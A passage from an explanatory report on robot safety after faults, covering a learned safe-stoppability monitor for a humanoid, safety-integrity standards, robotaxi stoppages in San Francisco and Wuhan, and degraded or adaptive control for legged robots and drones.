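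Another option is to keep the power on and bring the robot to a stable stance. This avoids the fall, but it requires working motors, joint sensors and balance software. A robot that uses this fallback still needs a controlled collapse for faults in those parts.

### From which states can a Unitree G1 stop?

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. Its fallback was a learned policy that brought the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a set position. For each state x, they defined

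V(x) is the probability that the fallback, started in state x, brings the robot to the standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation.

The safe-stoppable set contains every state x for which V(x) is at least a chosen value α. If α is 0.99, the fallback succeeds at least 99% of the time from each state in the set. The set depends on the fallback, so a better fallback would make it larger.

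The researchers couldn't safely make a real robot fall thousands of times, so they took states from recorded runs, started the fallback from each one in a simulator and labelled the state by the result. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the state. To save work, they took more samples from parts of the runs where the network predicted poorly. With 7,339 labelled states, this method identified 87.9% of the unstoppable ones. Sampling evenly took 12,564 states to reach 89.2%.

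The researchers sampled states evenly from 54 simulated runs and found that 28.7% were unstoppable, so pressing the emergency stop at a random moment in those runs would have caused an accident more than a quarter of the time. Most of these accidents were collisions, not falls. The lower body stood still while the arms hit something on their way to the set position. This happened mainly when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, because the fallback policy had no information about the surroundings. A fallback that first moved the arms back along the path they had taken might avoid many of these collisions.

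The table applies the monitor's measured rates at four alarm thresholds to 1,000 states. Of these, 300 are unstoppable, which is close to the share in the simulated runs.

| Setting | Unstoppable states flagged | Stoppable states cleared | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% | 2 | 266 |
| Cautious | 96.5% | 88.3% | 11 | 82 |
| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% | 18 | 45 |
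| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% | 55 | 8 |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in 564 of the 1,000 states, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little work done.

The monitor was also less accurate on a floor with higher friction, where it flagged only 74.7% of unstoppable states, compared with 88.8% under the usual conditions. Sun and colleagues explain that feet normally slip a little during a sudden stop, which absorbs some of the energy. If the feet grip too well, the robot tips over them. More grip can therefore make a humanoid less safe, whereas the wheeled warehouse robot has trouble with too little.

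On five new runs with the real robot, the monitor flagged 94.1% of unstoppable states and cleared 70.0% of stoppable ones. The researchers replayed the recorded states in the simulator and ran the fallback there rather than on the robot. The figures therefore measure how well the monitor predicted the simulator's result on real movements. A designer would still need physical stops, perhaps with the robot on a safety rope, to find out whether the simulator is right.

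The monitor also has to predict an unstoppable state early enough for the robot to stop before entering it, just as a Simplex decision module needs a margin. If the alarm comes only once the robot is in that state, the fallback will probably fail. Sun and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to the switching logic for future work, so their results don't yet show how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

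### Does 99% accuracy meet safety integrity level 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) because it can flag over 99% of unstoppable states, but that figure alone doesn't support the claim. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four such levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

IEC 61508 sets different targets depending on how often a safety function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, SIL 2 means an average probability of dangerous failure on demand of at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100. A monitor that misses 0.6% of unstoppable states would fall within this range if nothing else could fail. This range might apply to an emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant, but not to a humanoid that enters unstoppable states on every run.

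For functions needed more often, SIL 2 requires between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the same range as performance level d. If the robot entered an unstoppable state only once an hour and each missed detection counted as a dangerous failure, a miss rate of 0.62% would give 6.2 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures an hour, about 6,200 times the upper limit.

The target, like a performance level, applies to the whole safety function, so a correct alarm doesn't count as a success if the robot then falls. IEC 61508 also requires evidence about the hardware's structure and about how engineers specified, developed and tested the software. An accuracy test provides little of that evidence.

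Even the 99% figure holds only for one setting in simulation. On the real runs, the monitor missed 5.9% of unstoppable states, which is too many even for the more lenient target. The monitor could still serve as an extra layer to reduce bad stops, as long as the safety case doesn't depend on it.

### A standard for robots that have to balance

ISO's robotics committee is working on rules for this kind of machine. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Part 2 will cover their integration into workplaces.

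The document was a committee draft in mid-2026 and still has to go through further comments and votes, so 2028 is a realistic publication date. Until then, no dedicated international standard specifies how a humanoid should respond to an emergency stop. Makers have to choose a fallback, such as a stable stance or a controlled collapse, in their own risk assessments and show that it is safe for their robot.

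Even the finished standard won't cover many humanoids. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict public access, and it doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that helps in someone's home would fall just as hard, but it would need a different standard, such as ISO 13482.

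## What happens when stopping is itself dangerous?

A robot can brake correctly and still endanger people by stopping in the wrong place. A stationary robotaxi may block an ambulance, or another car may hit it on a fast road. But moving it can be worse if its software has misjudged its surroundings. Robotaxis are the best-documented examples because they stop on public streets, in front of passengers, officials and bystanders with phones. Often the car had good reason to stop, and the harm came from what it did next or from many other cars stopping at the same time.

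### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation commissioned by Cruise, traces the dragging of a pedestrian by a Cruise robotaxi to the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over often makes sense after a collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another collision. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic.

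That was the last of several errors, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists the earlier ones. The software didn't recognise that the other car was about to hit the pedestrian in the next lane, and it lost track of her after that impact. When it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over someone. It also failed to detect her while the robotaxi was dragging her, although parts of her legs were visible to one of its cameras.

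The fallback therefore relied on a wrong assessment of the situation. Braking to a halt had required little information, but pulling over safely required confirming that nobody was under the car. The software had detected nobody there, which is weak evidence when the sensors have a poor view of that space. A designer could instead require positive evidence that the space is clear before the car moves again.

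*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car could have waited for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to move. The worker might well have noticed the problem, since Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, though that doesn't prove they would have seen the pedestrian before the car moved. But under this report's earlier decision rule, even a small chance that someone is under the car outweighs a few minutes of blocked traffic.

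### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for a person works only if one is available, and on 20 December 2025 too many Waymo robotaxis requested help at once. When a car requests help, a remote operator can advise it on the safest action but doesn't take control, and the car then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that the car should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks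 as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Figures from a city hearing the following March were less favorable to Waymo. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's own data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, a number it had at first withheld as a trade secret. City officials said each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to confuse stops with cars. A Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 robotaxis entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so on average each stopped about twice.

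People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three of the 1,593 stops, or about one in 530, directly hindered the emergency services. The stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The hearing summary reports no deaths or injuries from these delays, but the rate is high for a manoeuvre that is meant to be the cautious choice.

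City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A safe state has to last until someone intervenes, so the design has to account for how long it takes to get help.

Accounts of the cause differ on whether the cars lost contact with their base. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that they did, when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's account doesn't mention a loss of contact, and a backlog of requests could form only if many requests got through. Some cars may also have lost their connection, but overload explains the published facts better.

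### How a queue grows

CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to assist its whole fleet. Waymo hasn't published how many requests these workers received during the blackout or how long each request took, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour 1,800 cars are waiting. The last car in the queue will wait

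1,800 / 140 ≈ 13 minutes.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming that requests arrive evenly.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | None |
| 140 | 0 | None |
| 160 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 200 | 1,800 | 13 minutes |
| 280 | 4,200 | 30 minutes |

Nothing goes wrong up to 140 requests a minute, so a company could run its service for years without learning that it has too few assistants to handle a blackout. Small outages would not reveal the shortage either.

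The example needs a fleet of several thousand cars, because each car can wait for only one answer at a time. With 800 cars, the queue could never exceed 800 requests, and the longest wait would be just under 6 minutes. If cars in San Francisco waited much longer than that, either requests took more than 30 seconds each or something else was holding the cars up, such as other stopped cars.

The queue also outlasts the emergency. If requests fall to 100 a minute after the first half hour, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it.

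A company can avoid the queue by hiring more assistants or by having the cars send fewer requests. In the example, 100 assistants could handle 200 requests a minute. So could the original 70 if the software handled three in ten requests itself. The company could also answer the most urgent requests first. If 20 of the 200 requests each minute come from cars standing in an intersection, ten assistants can answer them almost at once. The other 60 assistants then clear 120 requests a minute, so the last of the remaining cars waits 15 minutes instead of 13. The extra wait matters little if that car is beside the kerb.

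Real queues can be harder to manage. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that assistants may then have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also speculates that a car might reject every action its assistant suggests.

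### Why a fleet is different from a single car

A stop that is safe for one car can be unsafe when a whole fleet stops. Suppose each lane of a two-lane, one-way street has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blocked by a stopped robotaxi at any moment. If one lane is blocked, an ambulance can use the other. If the stops are independent, the chance that both lanes are blocked is 1 in a million.

In a blackout, the chance that a stopped robotaxi blocks each lane might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If the two lanes are blocked independently, the chance that both are blocked rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A hundredfold increase in stopped cars therefore makes the ambulance ten thousand times more likely to be blocked. The true figure could be higher, because a car stopped in one lane makes the next robotaxi more likely to stop beside it.

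Cars in a fleet share software, a mobile network, a group of assistants and often the weather. A problem with any of these can affect many cars at once, just as redundant sensors can fail together if they share a power supply. Testing one car's fallback on an empty road doesn't show what happens when many cars are affected together.

Robots can also fail together when the same event drains their batteries. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks caused a traffic jam, and a number of Waymo's electric cars apparently ran out of charge while stuck in it (BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026)). Clearing the cars took several hours. A car with a flat battery can't pull over, so designers need to reserve enough charge for the fallback and have the car start it before reaching that reserve.

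### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 cars were affected. The police reported no injuries and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause.

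Some passengers could open the door and leave, but others were on elevated roads with fast traffic on both sides. One man told reporters that he sat in his car for nearly two hours while lorries passed and his calls for help failed to connect. The car then drove itself to the edge of the road, but he still didn't dare get out (HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*). Stopping had kept the faulty car from driving on, but it had put him at risk of being hit from behind.

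Nobody has publicly established the cause. Customer service staff blamed the network. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that halted each car where it was. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its corrections by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

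If the commentary is right, the designers chose a poor response to a foreseeable fault. A car that has lost only its connection still has working cameras, steering and brakes, so it could look for a place to pull over by itself. The man's car eventually reached the roadside, although its connection may have returned by then. If the fault instead disabled the cars' own driving software, an immediate stop might have been the best option left. The published evidence isn't enough to determine which happened.

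### Driving into a flood or blocking the street

Waymo's experience with flooding shows that carrying on and stopping can both cause harm. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars was travelling without passengers in San Antonio, Texas, when it came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but continued, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later (WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026)).

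Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, the software could slow a car for water on the road without stopping it. The monitor worked, since it detected that the car might be leaving its qualified envelope, but the response was wrong because it let the car continue out of the envelope at a lower speed.

Slowing down helps little if the water is deep enough to lift the car. A 2,200 kg car floats once it displaces 2,200 litres of water. If its underside has an area of 8 m² and sits 15 cm above the road, that takes 27.5 cm of water above the underside, or about 43 cm in total. The tyres lose much of their grip before the car floats. A camera shows only the water's surface, so it can be hard to tell whether the water is 10 cm or 50 cm deep.

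On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and a Waymo car temporarily blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that it stood in the lane with the shallowest water, the one other drivers would have wanted to use. Another car was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars. A passenger in one of them said that remote staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it into the right-hand lane.

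These reports don't establish whether the software stopped the Oak Street car on purpose or the car was unable to continue. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) had suggested in May that the behaviour in Texas was an overcorrection for earlier Waymo cars stopping in traffic for small puddles. This is a guess based on a video, but the tradeoff is real. If the software uses a single depth threshold, raising it sends more cars into floods, and lowering it makes more of them stop for puddles.

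Being swept away is the more serious harm because it could drown the passengers, while a car blocking a street usually only delays other people. To compare the risks with invented numbers, if a car entering water of unknown depth has a 1 in 200 chance of being swept away, and this kills a passenger 1 time in 10, driving on carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of a death. If a stopped car blocks its lane for half an hour, an ambulance on an urgent call needs the lane in 1 case in 100, and the delay is fatal in 1 in 100 of those cases, stopping carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a death.

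With these numbers, stopping is five times safer. That advantage would disappear if enough cars stopped at once to block the ambulance's other routes and make a fatal delay five times as likely.

Both risks can often be avoided. A car that detects the water early can stop before it, turn round or wait at the kerb. The company can also keep its cars off the road. Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. that day, when cars were already stuck. For the next storm it paused the service earlier, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the forecast rain, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. An early pause means fewer rides but keeps cars out of the water. However, it depends on a forecast, which isn't available for a substation fire.

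### What companies and regulators have changed

After the blackout, Waymo updated its software so that cars receive information about a regional power cut and can cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the hearing, the company also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each assistant looks after or when it would have more capacity. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out whether the next large blackout would produce another queue.

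Waymo first responded to floods by restricting where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy, but this did not immediately solve the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that the company issued a software update but later had to pause its service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street.

California has focused on access for emergency services. A state law, AB 1777, covers communication between robotaxi companies and first responders, who can electronically mark off an emergency scene to keep robotaxis away. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait of nearly an hour with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) mentions fines from 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles.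 In July 2026, the city's mayor asked the state for further standards on major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A federal lawmaker also proposed national standards (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

An electronic boundary keeps cars from driving up to a fire, but it doesn't move a car that has already stopped beside one. To clear that car, responders need someone who answers the phone or a way to move it themselves. Waymo lets them disengage the driving system and move the car by hand. The head of San Francisco's emergency department objects that this turns her colleagues into "default roadside assistance".

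On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). The order followed incidents with emergency vehicles and construction zones, the subject of one of the recalls mentioned earlier. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state. In effect, the regulator narrowed the operational design domain instead of asking for a better fallback.

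China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that it had resumed them by July. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan partly returned in August, mainly in the suburbs. A draft national standard completed in June addresses the suspected cause: it requires the vehicle to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

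The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) manages vehicle rules that many countries outside the United States apply. Its Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, in cars that still have a driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. The original 2020 version required the car to slow down within its lane with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 60 km/h at that rate takes about 35 m. Later amendments allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, from which the same braking takes about 163 m, and permitted lane changes, so a car can move to the hard shoulder. UNECE members have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, including vehicles without a driver. It would require a manufacturer to justify its choice of fallback in a safety case, a structured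 argument backed by evidence.

### Do these events refute stopping as a default?

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars needed less human involvement. He told CBS News that they could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had "set ourselves up for failure" by requiring one. On this view, the blackout showed that the cars were designed to be too cautious, because the software could cross dark intersections, as it did thousands of times, and its requests for permission caused the jams.

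The 7,000 crossings are evidence for this view, but weaker evidence than they seem. Waymo didn't say how many of them followed a confirmation from an assistant, and the ones that did show little about how the cars would manage alone. Even if all 7,000 were unassisted and free of injuries, the rule of three would only put the risk of an injury below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing. Crossings on the same night in the same city are also far from independent.

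In the Cruise collision, by contrast, the first stop was right, and the harm came from software that moved the car again without human approval. A rule of "less human involvement" would not have helped the pedestrian. Designers can account for both events by treating the two situations differently. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so a car can wait for a person, provided its request is handled first. Dark traffic signals affect hundreds of cars at once, and waiting in an intersection is itself dangerous, so the car needs a response that works without help.

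Defenders of stopping reply that most of these cars never reached a safe state. Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016 should include a minimum level of safety that a stop must meet to qualify. He adds that a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not may not deserve the label "level 4", which is for cars that can handle their own fallback. It would arguably belong in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

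This reply explains most of the evidence. A car in a dark intersection, on an elevated road or in the only shallow lane of a flooded street had stopped in a bad place, and in several cases a better one was probably within reach. But the same reply could be used to defend the principle after any failure, since one can always say afterwards that the safe state was badly chosen. To avoid this, designers have to specify in advance where a car may stop, how long it may stay there and how many others may stop at the same time.

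A large fleet may struggle to meet those limits. If each parked car takes up 6 m of kerb, 800 cars need nearly 5 km of free space, which may not exist in a crowded city and is hard to reach once traffic has stopped. Early in the blackout, Waymo's cars were still getting through the intersections with little trouble. The company kept the service running, partly to finish trips and partly because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. By evening, many cars could no longer get out of the way. Like the warehouse robot approaching an obstacle, a fleet has to start its fallback while there is still room to complete it.

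## When should a robot keep working after a fault?

A robotaxi that has lost only its network connection may be safer driving to the kerb than stopping in a fast lane. A robot can reasonably keep working after a fault if engineers have tested it with that fault. If they haven't, the robot has to improvise. Improvising often works in experiments, but there is too little evidence to rely on it near people unless stopping would be worse.

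### Degraded modes and improvised adaptation

A degraded mode keeps the robot inside its qualified envelope. In improvised adaptation, the software changes how the robot moves in response to a fault that engineers haven't tested.

Tested and improvised responses to a fault can look identical. A four-legged robot limping on three legs may be using a gait that engineers tested 1,000 times with a failed left knee, or one that its software generated two seconds ago. A tested gait also becomes improvised if the robot is carrying a load that wasn't part of the tests.

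### How engineers build a degraded mode

One method is to add a spare channel. Suppose the warehouse robot has two brakes, each able to supply the full 1.5 m/s² by itself. If one fails, the robot can still brake as before, so its braking is fail-operational.

If each brake supplies only half the deceleration, a robot with one working brake has to drive more slowly. With a deceleration of 0.75 m/s², it can drive at up to 1.1 m/s and still stop within 1.05 m, its normal stopping distance from full speed. Engineers would have to test this, partly because a robot that brakes on one side tends to turn.

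The degraded mode also needs a time limit, because a second fault could leave the robot with no brakes. If the remaining brake fails at a rate of λ per hour and the designer accepts a probability P that it fails before the robot reaches a safe state, the limit is approximately

T = P/λ.

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and P = 1 in a million, the robot can keep working for 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. That is enough time to finish a 60 m trip, which takes 55 seconds at 1.1 m/s, and then park.

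This calculation assumes that the two brakes fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that whatever damaged the first brake also damaged the second, limiting how long the robot keeps working cannot reduce the risk below 2%. The robot should therefore test the second brake before continuing.

A robot also has to choose the right degraded mode. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with a separate set of network layers for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg and two failed hind legs. A fault-detection network chooses which set controls the robot. In simulation, this design scored higher than a single network of similar size in every fault condition. The score is based on things like following speed commands and moving smoothly, so it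 doesn't show how often the robot fell.

A designer using these controllers as degraded modes would have to test the detector too, because a wrong diagnosis would select a gait meant for a fault in a different leg. Turrisi and colleagues also left out faults in single right legs, assuming they mirror those on the left. That is reasonable for research, but a robot with an off-centre load isn't symmetrical.

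### A drone that gives up its heading

A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can stay in the air after losing one if it stops controlling which way it faces. Two of its rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. If one stops, the drone can stay level only by nearly stopping the opposite rotor. The remaining two turn in the same direction, so the body spins the other way, at a speed limited by air resistance.

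*Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) credits earlier research with the idea of giving up control of heading to keep control of everything else. The quadcopter then spins, which helps it correct tilt. According to *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020), a quadcopter that has lost a rotor can correct a tilt in one direction but not in the opposite one. As the body turns, the direction it can't correct turns too, and the errors cancel out over each rotation.

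In *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (2021), researchers stopped one rotor of a hovering quadcopter. The quadcopter began to spin but held its position, and its rotation steadied within 2 seconds. The researchers triggered the failure by hand, so the test doesn't include the time a drone would need to detect a real failure.

*Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) describes a controller that avoids that delay because it needs no information about the fault. In outdoor flights with satellite navigation and onboard sensors, it stabilised a quadcopter that had lost one, two or three rotors, without any change to its settings. It controlled the drone's position best when only one rotor was lost.

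The drone can't fly on two rotors for long. Each must carry half the weight instead of a quarter, and in the ideal case the power a rotor needs is proportional to its thrust raised to the 1.5. The drone therefore needs about 41% more power in total, so a battery that normally lasts 10 minutes in a hover lasts about 7. If the two rotors can't produce twice their normal hovering thrust, the drone sinks.

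A drone doesn't need to hold a heading to descend vertically, so this control method could serve as a degraded mode for landing. Engineers would have to test the touchdown as well as the hover. If the drone makes two turns a second, a landing leg 20 cm from its centre hits the ground moving sideways at 2.5 m/s, which could tip the drone over.

### A damaged robot that experiments

The best-known early work on improvised adaptation is from Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage without diagnosing it and without a plan for each kind. Their method works as follows:

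1. Before the robot goes to work, a computer simulates millions of movements and stores about 13,000 different gaits with the speed it predicts for each.
2. When the robot senses that it is walking badly, it tries a stored gait that looks promising and measures its speed.
3. It updates the prediction for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on the broken leg turns out to be slow, the predictions for similar gaits fall too.
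4. It repeats the last two steps until it has found a gait faster than 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

The researchers shortened one leg, cut power to one leg, or removed one or two legs. The robot needed a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find a new gait. The paper's summary gives the time as less than two minutes, but the slowest 5% of recoveries took more than 134 seconds. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 m/s for a standard gait on the damaged robot. A robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin also recovered from 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints.

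The robot in that experiment had to stop working to try out gaits. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presents a method that lets a robot recover while continuing its task and taking obstacles into account.

### Recent results with failed joints

Newer systems usually learn by trial and error on many simulated faults before deployment. Once deployed, the controller infers from the robot's recent movements that something is wrong.

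*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) adds a second network to an existing policy for a Franka arm. The network compares the commands for each joint with how the joint actually moved, then corrects the arm's next movement by up to a tenth of the maximum command. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar correction for a robot hand that turns a cube. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai et al., 2026) estimates which leg joint has failed on a Go2 with an arm on its back, and keeps the robot from leaning onto that leg when it reaches for something.

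The table gives results from simulation.

| Study | Fault | What counts as success | Ordinary controller | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoshnazar and colleagues | A locked arm joint, absent from fault training | Task completed | 24.8% | 59.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | One of six command faults in a hand joint | Cube kept turning, not dropped | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A leg joint with a tenth of its torque | No fall | 37.5% | 91.8% |
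| Zhong and colleagues | A leg joint with no torque | No fall | 29.4% | 80.8% |

The benefit of adaptation depends on the fault. The ordinary hand controller already worked with most faults, so adaptation added only 3.5 percentage points. But a constant error in the commands to an index-finger joint lowered the ordinary controller's success rate by about 52 points. In the table's last row, the hardest fault for the legged robot was a dead calf joint, which still made it fall in about a third of trials.

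Robots can handle some faults they weren't trained on, but not all. Khoshnazar and colleagues trained their network with four of the arm's joints locked in turn, and the table shows how it did with a fifth locked. In 30 trials on a real arm with joints locked by software, the network succeeded 85% of the time when it had trained on the locked joint and 70% when it hadn't. It also worked with some other kinds of fault but failed with others. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a robot that hadn't been trained with locked joints stayed upright in 91.1% of trials with them.

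Deng and colleagues warn that their results don't establish robustness to faults more severe than those they tested. They also injected only one fault at a time, by altering the commands in software, which may not reproduce how a joint with a broken gear behaves.

Training on more faults can make a policy less successful on new hardware. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) tested a grasping policy with one finger joint stuck from the start. The fault lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 81.7% on combinations of arms and hands seen in training. Training with such faults reduced this drop from 7.3 to 5.1 points, but it also lowered the success rate on new combinations from 51.2% to 34.8%. The developers therefore trained the final version without faults.

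An adaptive controller also has to start correcting early. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked a joint for part of a task and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the robot was working normally again. By then the arm was in a position from which the policy had not learned to continue.

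Like the earlier tests of learned policies, most of these studies count unfinished tasks or falls, not injuries. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) comes closer to measuring injuries. It blacked out or froze a real arm's cameras while the arm put a block into a bowl, and an operator recorded every trial in which the arm touched something it shouldn't have or dropped the block. Each policy ran only ten trials per condition, and even ten without an unwanted contact would be compatible with a contact rate of up to 26%.

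### Skild AI's claims

The robotics company Skild AI makes the broadest claims for adaptation. *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes one controller trained on 100,000 different simulated robots. The company says the controller can walk in robot bodies it has never trained on and adapts to broken legs, jammed wheels and lost limbs.

The technical evidence comes from *LocoFormer*, a paper by three of the company's researchers (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025). They tested the controller in simulation on ten robots it hadn't been trained on, each in 1,000 settings. On average, the robots covered 96% of the distance to their goal, or 98% if they first had five seconds to adapt. Controllers trained for each particular robot averaged 99%. These are strong results for new bodies, but the robots weren't damaged.

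Liu and colleagues describe demonstrations of real robots walking after damage. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds before walking. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

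No one outside Skild AI seems to have published a test of its controller. The Robot Report and Futurism's *Will Somebody Please Think of the Robots?* relay the company's account. An independent laboratory could check the claims by choosing faults that the company doesn't know about in advance and counting every fall. It would need about 60 trials without a failure to support a claim that the controller fails less than 5% of the time, and that claim would cover only faults like those it chose.

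### The case for adaptation

Khoshnazar and colleagues note that robots usually halt after a fault. They consider this safe, but say it has serious drawbacks when repairs are slow or the robot is hard to reach. A robot on another planet may be impossible to repair. If stopping means losing the robot for good, and continuing could do nothing worse, then under this report's decision rule continuing is at least as good as stopping, whatever the chance of failure.

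Some robots also have no safe state available. If a quadcopter loses a rotor, trying to keep it under control may be better than cutting the motors, even if the chance of success is poor. A legged robot may topple if its controller ignores a failed knee joint.

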